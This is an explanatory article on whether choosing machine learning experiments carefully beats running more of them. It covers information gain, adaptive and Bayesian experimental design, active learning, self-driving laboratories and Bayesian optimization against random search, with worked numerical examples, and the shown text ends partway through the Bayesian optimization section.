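# Does careful experiment selection beat running more experiments in machine learning research?

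## What does it mean to choose experiments better rather than run more?

Experiment selection means deciding which experiment to run next, including whether to run one at all. In machine learning, an experiment is usually a training run. A team changes one thing, such as the mix of training text or a hyperparameter (a setting, like the learning rate, chosen before training starts). It then trains a model, measures its performance, and decides whether to keep the change. With a fixed amount of computing, a team can do many runs with little thought about each, or think longer and do only the ones it is likely to learn the most from. Statisticians have worked on this choice since at least the 1950s. It matters more now that AI systems have begun to choose and run experiments themselves.

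### What a run costs

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems design experiments, prices an hour on an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used to train models, at $2.50 and an hour of an expert's salary at $119. At those rates, an hour of an expert's time costs about as much as 48 hours on one chip. A four-hour afternoon of deliberation costs $476, so it isn't worthwhile for a day-long run on one chip, which costs $60. A day-long run on a thousand chips costs $60,000, so the same afternoon pays for itself if it prevents one wasted run in a hundred.

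Large developers spend heavily on exploration of this kind. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final training runs of the models it released. They estimate that share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The remainder includes both experimental compute, meaning the computing used to run experiments, and the generation of synthetic training data. Still, these companies evidently spend more on finding out what works than on final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

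Researchers still have to ration compute, even with bigger budgets. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, an October 2026 post by the engineers who run the research institute's machines, describes about 150 researchers who share thousands of GPUs and at any moment request two to three times as many as the institute has. Under the old system, researchers set the priority of their own jobs, and eventually every job that ran was labeled "high". Some people ran empty jobs to reserve machines for later. The engineers replaced this system with budgets of GPU time, which managers divide among projects according to the impact they expect. This is also experiment selection, but at the level of projects, because the institute decides which lines of work deserve runs before anyone knows what the runs will be.

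Not all AI developers are short of computing power. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026) describes rivals forming alliances to get it and executives stepping in personally. Two months later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described startups that had rented more than they could use, and McKay (2026), in *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute*, adds that the surplus still has buyers. As long as it does, a wasted run costs a developer the money it could have made by reselling the computing time, even if the machine would otherwise have sat idle.

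### Three ways to learn more

A team can make faster progress by raising its throughput (the number of experiments it completes in a given time or with a given amount of compute), by choosing better experiments, or by learning more from each result. If it records only the final score of a run, it learns whether one change helped. If it also studies how the error fell during training and which kinds of examples the model still gets wrong, it may learn why, which will help it choose its next several experiments.

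These levers affect each other. Learning more from results improves later choices, and more results give a team more to learn from. None of them is enough on its own. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, observes that researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether laboratories that cannot outspend the leaders might out-think them, but notes that testing whether an idea still works at large scale itself takes a lot of compute.

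Jaffe and Sherburn use "experimental taste" to mean skill at designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them once someone has set the problem. Research taste is broader and also includes picking problems worth solving.

### Two ways to measure the gain

If a careful team beats a careless one on the same budget, its advantage can be measured in two ways. The compute multiplier is how many times as much experimental compute the careless team needs to reach the same result. The performance multiplier is how much better the careful team's final result is on the same budget.

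Jaffe and Sherburn illustrate both multipliers with a human expert and an AI system that each get 40 hours on one chip. The system takes 20 hours to match the expert's final score, so its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. It then keeps improving and finishes at 1.5 on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution scores 1, so its performance multiplier is 1.5. Neither number includes the compute the system uses for thinking.

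Choosing experiments better and running more of them can have very different effects, because research usually has diminishing returns. In a simple model, the quality of ideas is normally distributed with a mean of zero and is measured in standard deviations. A team draws ideas at random, tests each with one run, and keeps the best. The expected quality of the best idea depends on the number of runs as follows.

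| Random runs | Expected best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

Each row uses ten times as many runs as the row above it and adds a smaller improvement. Going from 100 runs to 1,000 improves the best result by 29%. So a method that needed only 100 runs to match the best of 1,000 random runs would have a compute multiplier of 10 but a performance multiplier of only 1.29. A team would need about two million random runs to double the best result from 100.

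The performance multiplier also depends on the units used to measure results. If an idea's value grows exponentially with its score, going from 2.51 to 3.24 roughly doubles the value of the winning idea. The compute multiplier hardly changes, since it depends only on how many runs are needed to get equally far. That makes it the steadier measure for comparing methods across different problems, but "ten times" refers to the compute needed and indicates little about the size of the discovery.

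### Information gained and best result found

To choose well, a team needs a way to score an experiment before running it. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the classic score in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Now called expected information gain, it is the uncertainty before the experiment minus the average uncertainty after it, across its possible results. Lindley measured uncertainty using Claude Shannon's entropy.

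EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − E<sub>y</sub> H[p(θ | y, ξ)]

Here ξ is the design of the experiment, θ is what the team wants to know, and y is the outcome, which nobody has seen yet. H is entropy, measured in bits. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p. E<sub>y</sub> is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the team thinks it is.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new training method beats the old one, and a single run gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the team starts out undecided, its uncertainty is 1 bit. Either result leaves it 80% sure, with 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits. If the team is already 90% sure that the new method wins, it starts at 0.47 bits, and the same run has an expected gain of only 0.10 bits. In the limit, there is no need to run an experiment whose outcome one can already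 predict exactly, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*.

A single result can leave a team less certain than before. If the confident team sees the new method lose, its confidence drops from 90% to 69% and its uncertainty rises to 0.89 bits. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the mathematics, notes that expected information gain, the average over possible outcomes, is never negative and is zero only when the outcome has no bearing on the question. These calculations depend on the team's own model of what might happen, and Rainforth and colleagues concede that rules of thumb may serve better where nobody can build an accurate model.

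Lindley meant the measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A machine learning team usually has a decision to reach, since it wants the best model it can get. These two goals can easily require different experiments. Suppose one untested setting will certainly fall short of the current record, but by an unknown amount, while another will probably equal the record and has a small chance of beating it. Testing the first setting may remove more uncertainty, but it cannot improve the record. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same difference between two families of algorithms that share nearly all their machinery. Active learning samples wherever its statistical model is least certain, to make that model accurate everywhere. Bayesian optimization also chooses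 each trial with a statistical model fitted to earlier results, but it looks for the single best point and mostly avoids poor regions.

In *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, Go, Qian and Yoon (2026) chose designs for the decisions they would inform, such as how to manage an epidemic or control drug doses. They found that a much wider range of designs was nearly optimal than the information measure suggested. When only the decision matters, researchers can therefore tune some designs less finely.

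The opposite mistake is to run whatever looks best at the moment. *Active Inference with People* (2026) warns that such a greedy policy fails to explore alternatives that might turn out better. One remedy is to seek information about where the best setting lies, which brings a team's two goals much closer together. This is possible because θ, as Rainforth and colleagues note, can be almost any quantity, including the location of a function's optimum.

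### What a mediocre predictor is worth

To see how much selection helps in the model of random ideas, suppose the team proposes ten ideas before each run, scores them all with a predictor, and tests only the one with the highest score. The predictor might be a researcher's hunch, a language model's forecast or a small trial run. We measure how good the predictor is by the correlation r between its scores and the true quality of the ideas. Drug discovery researchers call this correlation predictive validity.

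With r = 0.5, the predictor explains only a quarter of the variation in quality. The top score among ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Half of that advantage carries over to true quality, so the idea the team tests is on average 0.77 standard deviations better than a random one. The tested ideas also vary slightly less than random ones, with a standard deviation of 0.91. The expected best of 100 such runs is therefore about 0.77 + 2.51 × 0.91, or 3.06, and a small correction for skew brings it to 3.07. A team choosing at random would need about 570 runs to do as well.

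| Correlation of the predictor | Best of 100 selected runs | Random runs needed to match | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.51 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 150 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 570 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 3.22 | 920 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 1,000 | 1.29 |

Most of the benefit comes well before the predictor is perfect. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.5 improves the expected best result from what 150 random runs would give to what 570 would, while going from 0.8 to 1 adds very little. Even a perfect predictor can only find the best of the 1,000 ideas, so with ten proposals per run the compute multiplier cannot exceed 10. A team with a decent predictor may gain more by proposing more ideas than by improving the predictor. With a hundred proposals per run and r still at 0.5, the expected best result rises to 3.50, equivalent to about 2,500 random runs. This makes the strong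 assumption that the predictor is as accurate among extreme ideas as among ordinary ones.

The multiplier also grows as the target gets harder. Selecting with r = 0.5, the team needs about 21 runs to match 100 random ones, a multiplier of a little under five. To match 100 selected runs, the random team needs 5.7 times as many.

Predictions also use resources, so selection is worthwhile only if they use less than the skipped runs would have. In the example with r = 0.5, the team makes 1,000 predictions to save 470 runs, so each prediction must use less than about 47% of the resources of a run. With a weaker predictor, at r = 0.1, the 1,000 predictions save only 50 runs, and each must use less than 5%. The model also makes both selection and random testing look better than they are in practice, because it assumes that each run reveals an idea's true quality, when real runs are noisy and the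 apparent winner is sometimes just lucky.

### Runs in sequence and runs at once

The order of the runs matters a great deal in practice, although it has made no difference so far because the predictor never improved. A team uses serial compute for one run after another, which lets it learn between runs, and parallel compute for many runs at once. A hundred day-long runs use the same number of chip-hours whether one machine does them in a hundred days or a hundred machines do them in one day. But a team with one machine can revise its plans up to 99 times, while a team running all hundred at once must choose every design before seeing any results. Rainforth and colleagues judge adaptive designs usually more effective than fixed ones for this reason.

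Jaffe and Sherburn measured their compute multiplier on one chip running one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean reaching that score in the same time on half the hardware, because a larger cluster allows more experiments per round of learning, while a longer schedule allows more rounds.

In the model of random ideas, pausing halfway to study the results can more than double the value of the same compute. Suppose a team has 100 runs and starts with a poor predictor, r = 0.1. If it launches all 100 at once, its expected best result is 2.65. If it instead runs 50, studies the results, and thereby raises its correlation to 0.5 for the other 50, its expected best is about 2.9, which random testing would need about 350 runs to reach.

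## How much can adaptive experimental design save?

In an adaptive design, a team chooses each experiment after seeing the results of the earlier ones. In the best case, this saves nearly all the compute. Suppose a training recipe worked last month but fails now, and one of the 1,000 code changes since then caused the failure. A run with only the first 500 changes shows which half contains the bad change, each later run halves what is left, and about ten runs find it. With N changes, the search takes about log₂ N runs. A team that had to choose all its runs in advance would need 999 to be certain of the answer, because it couldn't know which two neighboring versions to compare. The compute multiplier is therefore about 100, and it grows with the number of changes. For a million changes, 20 runs replace about a million, a multiplier of 50,000.

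No design can beat halving here, because a run that either works or fails provides at most one bit of information, and identifying one of 1,000 equally likely changes takes almost ten bits. With halving, nearly every run provides the full bit. A run with only the first ten changes will work 99% of the time, so its expected information gain is 0.08 bits.

### What erodes the gain

Training failures are often intermittent. If each run gives the right answer only 80% of the time, plain halving finds the faulty change only when ten answers in a row are right, which happens about 11% of the time. *Active Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, warns that binary search works badly with even a little noise. A better procedure keeps a probability for every change, tests near the point that splits the probability in half, and never rules any change out completely. Each run then provides at most 0.28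 bits of information, so the search takes at least about 36 runs. A team that tests blindly also has to repeat its runs, so this kind of noise slows both teams and does not remove the adaptive team's advantage.

Adaptive selection saves less when no simple rule fits the data. Theorists study this using a learner that must find a rule for sorting examples into two classes, using as few labels as possible. If the available rules are thresholds and one of them is perfect, the learner can get its error below ε with labels for about log(1/ε) well-chosen examples, compared with about 1/ε random ones. As *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) recounts, Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford proved in 2006 that savings of this kind are still possible with noise, for thresholds and some flat boundaries, provided the target accuracy is low.

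Beyond that accuracy, the exponential saving turns into a fixed factor. If even the best rule misclassifies a share ν of the examples, getting within a small margin ε of that rule takes on the order of ν²/ε² labels when the learner chooses them well, against ν/ε² when it chooses at random. The ratio is 1/ν, so if the best rule is wrong 10% of the time, careful selection saves a factor of roughly ten at most, at any target accuracy. The saving is limited because selection works by skipping examples on which all the plausible rules agree. When the best rule makes many mistakes, the learner can't rule out other rules that disagree with it on a similar share of the examples, so it has to keep getting labels for the examples on which they disagree.

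On some problems, active learning can't save even that much. *Activized Learning* (2011) constructs a noisy case in which a learner that gets labels for randomly chosen examples needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, and no active method improves on that rate. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) proves savings when any rule almost as accurate as the best one also classifies almost all examples the same way. The algorithm in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) needs at most about log |H| times as many labels as the best possible algorithm, where |H| is the number of rules under consideration, but the best possible algorithm may itself do no better than random sampling.

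Binary search also relies on each test revealing something about untested positions. If only a narrow window of learning rates works and the team doesn't know where it is, a failed run rules out little beyond the settings right next to it. A careful team then has to search almost everywhere, just as a careless one would. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) measures this property with a "star number", the largest number of examples among which any one could be the only exception to some baseline rule, so that the learner has to check them all. The star number is 2 for a threshold and infinite for a window that may be arbitrarily narrow.

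Extra hyperparameters also make the search harder. Suppose training fails above some learning rate, this limit depends on the batch size in an unknown way, and each hyperparameter has 100 possible settings. Searching for the limit separately at each batch size takes 7 × 100 = 700 runs, compared with 10,000 for a full grid. A third hyperparameter raises these numbers to 70,000 and a million. The compute multiplier is still about 14, but both numbers are more runs than the team can do. The team has to assume that the boundary has a simple shape to make progress. If the boundary is flat, for example, the number of runs may grow only in proportion to the number of hyperparameters.

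### Finding the best of several options

Often a team just wants to know which of several recipes is best, and repeated runs of the same recipe give different scores. Statisticians call this best-arm identification. If option i trails the best by a gap Δᵢ, and the scores of repeated runs have standard deviation σ, a good adaptive method needs approximately this many runs:

runs ≈ C σ² Σ 1/Δᵢ²

C depends on how sure the team wants to be that it has found the best option. The sum covers all options, and the best option's gap is its lead over the runner-up. Because the gap is squared, an option half as far behind the best takes four times as many runs to rule out.

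Suppose a team compares 20 mixes of training data, and scores vary by one point between repeated runs. The best mix leads the runner-up by half a point and the other 18 by two points. The sum of the inverse squared gaps is 4 + 4 + 18 × 0.25, or 12.5. A team that gives every mix the same number of runs must give each as many as the closest pair needs, for a total of 20 × 4, or 80. Adaptive allocation therefore has a multiplier of 6.4. If all 19 rivals were half a point behind, both totals would be 80 and adaptive allocation would save nothing. If the 18 weak mixes were so bad that ruling them out took very few runs, the multiplier would approach 10.

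Adaptive design saves runs by dropping bad options early, and it saves many when most options are clearly bad. Most of the remaining runs go to telling the top two apart, where a wrong choice does the least harm. A team that is happy with either of them can stop much sooner.

### Batches

Halving takes ten runs, but they have to happen one after another. If each run takes a day, a team with spare machines may prefer to get its answer sooner and pay for more runs. With nine evenly spaced runs per round, it cuts the remaining range to a tenth each time. For the 1,000 code changes, the options include these:

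| Runs per round | Rounds | Total runs | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 37 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 16 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 1 |

Cutting the number of rounds from ten to three adds only 17 runs, which is worthwhile when time is short, but cutting it from two to one adds 937.

These batches work because the runs in each are spread out. If the team instead scored every possible run separately and picked the nine with the highest expected information gain, it would get nine adjacent versions in the middle of the range and learn hardly more than from one. *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* (Ren, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in neural network training. When a method scores more candidates, it finds better ones, but its top choices also become more alike.

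### Bayesian experimental design

Bayesian experimental design is a general procedure for questions that don't reduce to a threshold or a ranking. Suppose a large training run keeps becoming unstable. Before any test, the team believes there is a 50% chance that the learning rate is too high, a 30% chance that some of the data is corrupt, and a 20% chance that the numerical precision is too low. These beliefs are its prior. The team can test each explanation with a short run that removes the suspected cause. It expects removing the right cause to work 90% of the time and removing a wrong one to work 10% of the time, by luck.

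Next, the team simulates the outcome of each possible run. To simulate the run with a lower learning rate, it draws an explanation at random from the prior, then draws a result based on that explanation. Half of these simulated runs succeed. After a success, the team would be 90% sure that the learning rate was the cause. After a failure, it would assign probabilities of 10% to the learning rate, 54% to the data and 36% to the precision. This run's expected information gain is 0.53 bits. The same calculation gives 0.46 bits for removing the data and 0.36 for raising the precision, so the team lowers the learning rate.

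If the run fails, the team uses its updated beliefs as the new prior and repeats the calculation. Removing the data is now worth 0.53 bits, compared with 0.21 for repeating the first test. When runs need different amounts of compute, the team can divide each run's gain by the compute it uses. The data test would have been the better first choice if it had needed half as much compute as the others.

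With three explanations and two possible results, this calculation can be done by hand. In a realistic problem, the unknowns are continuous quantities, the outcome may be a whole curve, and the team has to recompute its beliefs for every simulated outcome. Scoring 100 designs with 1,000 simulated outcomes each, and 1,000 possible explanations for each outcome, takes 100 million evaluations of the model to choose one experiment. Halving the error of these nested averages takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Planning several experiments ahead is harder still, because ten designs with two results each give 3.2 million possible sequences of five experiments. Most methods therefore choose only the best next experiment.

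Evaluating a simple formula a hundred million times takes almost no compute compared with an experiment that runs for a day on a thousand chips. But if each evaluation is a slow simulation, the evaluations may take more compute than the experiment itself.

### When the true explanation is missing

Suppose the real cause of the instability is a faulty chip, which wasn't on the team's list. All three remedies fail. Each explanation predicted one success and two failures, so the results count equally against all three, and their probabilities stay at 50%, 30% and 20%. Comparing the explanations with each other can't show that they are all wrong, but these results had only an 8% chance under each one, which is a warning sign.

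A team that chooses experiments to maximize expected information gain may never run the one that would show its theory is wrong. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this with an example of two experiments. Under the team's theory, the first gives a noisy measurement of an unknown quantity, and the second has an average result of zero. The second's true average is not zero, but because the theory leaves nothing to learn from it, its expected information gain is zero. The first always has a positive expected gain, however many times it has been repeated, so the team keeps running it forever and grows more confident in a false theory.

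The proposed remedy is to choose a change to the theory and an experiment together. For each pair, the method predicts the experiment's result if the changed theory were true, then checks how well the current theory could explain that result using one setting of its parameters for all the experiments. It prefers pairs whose predicted results the current theory would explain poorly. After each real experiment, it updates a running measure of the evidence against the current theory as a whole and revises the theory only when that evidence passes a threshold fixed beforehand. The threshold keeps the chance of ever rejecting a correct theory below 5%, even though the method chooses its experiments as it goes.

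Ma and colleagues tested adaptive experimental design on 400 simulated physical systems, each with a mechanism missing from the initial theory. Every method could run up to 32 experiments.

| Method | Mechanisms recovered | Experiments used | Candidate theories fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments spread evenly | 47.0% | 30.9 | 38 |
| Wide library of candidate theories | 77.0% | 26.8 | 422 |
| Same evidence test, changes and experiments chosen separately | 79.5% | 21.6 | 68 |
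| Changes and experiments chosen together | 89.5% | 18.7 | 46 |

The paired method recovered more of the mechanisms than the wide search while fitting about a ninth as many theories, but it used only 30% fewer experiments. Its advantage over separate choice (third row) was larger when measured by experiment budget. With 32 experiments allowed, the paired method recovered 89.5% of the mechanisms, while separate choice recovered 87.5% with 64, a multiplier of more than 2. These figures exclude the method's training on 2,000 other systems to learn which pairs to propose.

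The method can find the right change only if someone has thought of it and put it on the list. On 200 further systems where the right change was not listed, the method correctly rejected everything on the list in 88% of cases and accepted a wrong theory in 5.5%.

### Choosing which examples to label

Researchers have tested adaptive selection most thoroughly for choosing which training data to label. A team has a large pool of unlabeled examples, pays experts to label some of them in batches, and retrains its model after each batch. In active learning, the team picks the examples that should help most, usually those with the least certain predictions or those that differ most from the examples already labeled. The obvious alternative is to pick examples at random.

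Choosing which examples to label at random is hard to beat with neural networks. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers 25 times with each selection method. On one standard dataset with 30% of the images labeled, random selection reached 80.36% accuracy and the best active method 80.25%, and no method differed significantly from random. When they trained the networks with modern techniques to reduce overfitting, accuracy rose for every method and the differences between methods nearly disappeared. They also found that two earlier papers had reported results for random selection 13 percentage points apart under identical settings, so a new method could look good only because it was compared with a weak baseline. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of work on wildlife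 recordings and images, treats repeated runs of the random baseline as the minimum standard of evidence. It includes a case where choosing a varied set of examples took just as many labels as random selection.

Tuning the model can matter more than choosing the data. Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, adjusted three settings of their classifier before starting and reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, where an earlier study had needed 1,000. With this tuning, even random selection beat the published results of several recent active learning methods. The total saving in labels was less than fivefold, because the tuning also used a separate labeled set five times the size of the initial training set.

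The same study found that active learning clearly helps on data with rare classes. If one example in a hundred belongs to the class of interest, labeling a hundred random examples will turn up about one of them, while labeling examples chosen by even a rough model can turn up many more. One of the methods tested, which combines uncertainty with variety, never did worse than random selection in any of the study's settings.

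The wrong selection method can do worse than random selection. Ren and colleagues ran eleven active methods on eight scientific prediction problems and varied only the number of candidates each method scored per label. Eight methods sometimes did worse than random selection. The other three, which all deliberately spread out their choices, always beat it narrowly. A team with a new problem can't easily find out in advance which method and settings will work, because each combination it tries needs its own set of labels. At larger scale, *Active Learning at the ImageNet Scale* (2021) found that popular methods failed to keep up with random selection in all settings, although a new method designed to do so succeeded.

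Past comparisons also contradict each other. In *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025) describe one study in which random selection beat most active learning strategies in 89% of experiments, and others in which picking uncertain examples consistently won. They suspect that much of the disagreement comes from how the tests were set up, including the dataset, batch size and measure of success, and that studies with different setups agree only by chance.

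### Label selection for language models

Results with language models are similar. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of answers, using a judge's choice of the better answer in each pair. Selecting the pairs actively brought little or no improvement over random pairs and made each cycle take about 20 times as long. Active selection did protect one small model, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. They tested only one active method, but they suggest that almost any sample of a pretrained model's own answers is informative, because the model has already learned so much and its answers are so varied. That explanation would apply to other active methods too.

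Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a clear gain in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. They trained models on math problems but used the correct answers to only 20% of them. For the rest, they treated the model's most frequent answer as correct. The table shows average scores on six math tests for three model sizes, in billions of parameters.

| How they chose the problems to label | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
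| At random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Where the model's answers varied most | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| Where a correction would matter most, judged with the correct answers in hand | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| By a trained predictor, which also discards doubtful problems | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems labeled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The trained predictor beat random selection by 3 to 8 points, but selection can't explain the whole gain. The selector in the third row uses information that no real selector has, and it gained only 0 to 4 points. The predictor did better because it also removed problems where the model's most frequent answer was probably wrong, and those problems had been damaging training. Picking the problems with the most varied answers, which is the standard method, did about as well as picking at random.

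A larger pool of candidates helps only if the method for scoring them is good. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for selecting 10,000 training examples that already had answers, first from 200,000 candidates and then from 5.8 million. The best method looked for examples resembling a few samples of the target task. Its lead over random selection balanced across data sources grew from about 4 points with the smaller pool to about 9 with the larger one. Proposing more ideas for each run has the same effect in the model of random ideas. But four of the seven methods tested on both pools did worse with the larger one. One of them picked the examples the model predicted worst, and its score fell from 34.2 points to 30.4, presumably because a larger pool contains more bad examples that are hard to predict.

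Some reports of enormous savings mix the effect of selection with other effects. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) report on models Google trained to recognize ads that break its rules. With 250 to 450 carefully selected examples labeled by experts, a smaller model did as well as it did with 100,000 crowdsourced examples, and a larger model did much better. But the experts' labels were far more reliable than the crowd's, and about 40% of the selected examples were violations, compared with 5% of the crowdsourced ones. Krause and Chang report no test with a few hundred random examples labeled by the same experts, so we can't tell how much of the saving came from selection. Selection ought to help with this problem, though, because violations are rare.

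When researchers measure the effect of selection alone, the savings tend to be modest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) studies how to choose which test questions to label when evaluating a model. Choosing them well saved 22.9% of the labels on average, a multiplier of 1.3.

### Self-driving laboratories

Adaptive design has a much better record in materials science and chemistry. In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects results from studies that compared such an algorithm with a reference strategy. The acceleration factor, a compute multiplier that counts experiments instead of compute, had a median of 6 and ranged from 1.3 to 100.

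Most studies compared their algorithm with random sampling, but others used a regular grid, human experts or another algorithm. Among the 19 factors in Adesiji and colleagues' list that compare an algorithm with random sampling, the median is 5. Only seven of all 33 factors come from new physical experiments. The others come from simulations or from replaying past experiments. The factor of 100, for instance, comes from a simulated search for metal films, in which the algorithm got as far in 100 steps as random sampling did in 10,000. Only about 40% of the studies on self-driving laboratories that they examined reported any such comparison, and researchers with disappointing results may have been less eager to publish one.

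The speedup also depends on the target. In one study of 3D-printed structures, which appears in the list twice, the algorithm was 18 times faster than a grid at reaching the grid's best result and 56 times faster at reaching the algorithm's own best result.

Acceleration tended to rise with the number of variables, although the results varied widely. Both strategies need more experiments as variables are added, but the increase is larger for random sampling because good settings become a tiny fraction of all possible settings. An adaptive algorithm can use earlier results to move toward the good settings, as long as nearby settings give similar results.

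Adesiji and colleagues also measured the performance multiplier over random sampling. It peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 experiments for a problem with four variables. Before that, the algorithm has too little data to choose well. Later, random sampling catches up, because once a team has tried most of the possibilities, the order of the experiments no longer matters. The multiplier's peak value ranged from 1.1 to 23, depending mainly on how much better the best possible result is than a typical one. In the study of printed structures, which had an acceleration factor of at least 18, the performance multiplier was only about 1.2.

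These laboratories gain so much more than teams that choose which data to label partly because they usually look for one excellent setting among a handful of variables. A classifier has to be right everywhere, so a random sample is already a good training set. The laboratories also tend to use simple statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty reasonably well, and they often choose one experiment at a time. Tuning a few hyperparameters is a lot like the laboratories' problem, but deciding which new research idea to try is less like it, since ideas don't lie along an axis where neighbors give similar results.

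Random sampling is also a weak baseline for a research team, because competent researchers don't choose experiments at random. In one study from the review, 50 expert chemists competed with an algorithm to find the best conditions for a reaction with ten variables. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the algorithm was ahead on average, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. In another study, where only temperature varied, experts took 13 or 14 trials to find the best setting and the algorithm took ten, which gives the factor of 1.3 at the bottom of the range. A team that already relies on expert judgment will therefore probably gain less from an algorithm than the median factor of 6, especially if it can run only a few experiments.

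## How far does Bayesian optimization beat random search?

Hyperparameter tuning resembles the problem a self-driving laboratory faces, and researchers have tried to automate it since the 1990s (Feurer and Hutter, 2019). They usually judge a tuning method by how much it gains over random search, which draws every trial's settings at random without using earlier results. Measured compute multipliers for Bayesian optimization over random search range from below 2 to above 100.

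### Why random search is hard to beat

Each random trial has a 5% chance of landing among the best 5% of settings, so the chance that at least one of n trials does so is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. For 60 trials, that is 95.4%. This probability doesn't depend on the number of hyperparameters.

However, the best 5% of settings may not be very good. If three hyperparameters matter and each has to fall in the right tenth of its range, only one setting in a thousand is good, and a team needs about 3,000 random trials for the same 95% chance of finding one. With six such hyperparameters, it needs about three million.

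Random search does well in practice because usually only a few hyperparameters matter. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) used this to explain why it beats grid search, which was then one of the two most common methods, along with tuning by hand. Suppose a team has nine runs and two hyperparameters, only one of which affects the result. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important one, three times each, while nine random runs test nine different values. Every further unimportant hyperparameter multiplies the number of runs in the grid without testing more values of the important one, but random search needs no extra runs.

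Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with grid search on eight image datasets, using neural networks with seven hyperparameters. Eight random trials matched or beat grids that averaged 100 trials. Only one to four of the hyperparameters mattered much on any dataset. The learning rate always did, but the others varied, so no single grid would have been efficient for all eight datasets. On the easiest dataset, four or eight random trials often did as well as much larger searches, so a cleverer method could save very few trials there.

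They also compared random search with human judgment, on networks with up to 32 hyperparameters. Earlier researchers had tuned these networks by alternating small grid searches with their own decisions about what to try next, averaging 41 trials per dataset. With 128 trials, random search found a worse model on three datasets, an equally good one on four and a better one on one. So the researchers did at least as well on seven of the eight datasets with about a third as many trials, although they could also apply what they had learned on earlier datasets to later ones.

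### One cycle of Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization automates this kind of judgment. It fits a statistical model, called a surrogate, that estimates the score of any setting and how uncertain that estimate is. It then picks the most promising setting, runs the trial, adds the result to its data and repeats.

The standard surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings have similar scores. Suppose a team is tuning a learning rate. Before any trials, it expects an accuracy of 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. It assumes the scores of two learning rates have a correlation of exp(−d²/2), where d is how many factors of ten separate the rates. The correlation is 0.61 for rates a factor of 10 apart and 0.14 for rates a factor of 100 apart. The first two trials give 70% accuracy at 0.0001 and 80% at 0.01.

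To predict the accuracy at 0.1, the Gaussian process weights each result by how informative it is about that point. The weights are 0.62 for the result at 0.01 and −0.07 for the distant one, so the prediction is 75 + 0.62 × 5 + (−0.07) × (−5), or about 78.4%. The two results explain 37% of the variance at 0.1, which reduces the standard deviation from 5 points to 4.0.

The most common rule for choosing among the predictions is expected improvement, the average amount by which a trial would beat the best score so far. Any worse result counts as zero improvement.

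EI(x) = (μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f*) / σ

Here μ and σ are the predicted score and its standard deviation at setting x, f* is the best score so far, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution and density. At a learning rate of 0.1, z is −0.39, so the expected improvement is −1.56 × 0.347 + 3.96 × 0.369, or 0.92 points. The table compares four candidates.

| Learning rate | Predicted accuracy | Standard deviation | Expected improvement |
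|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 75.0% | 3.0 | 0.06 |
| 0.003 | 78.2% | 2.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.03 | 79.8% | 2.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 78.4% | 4.0 | 0.92 |

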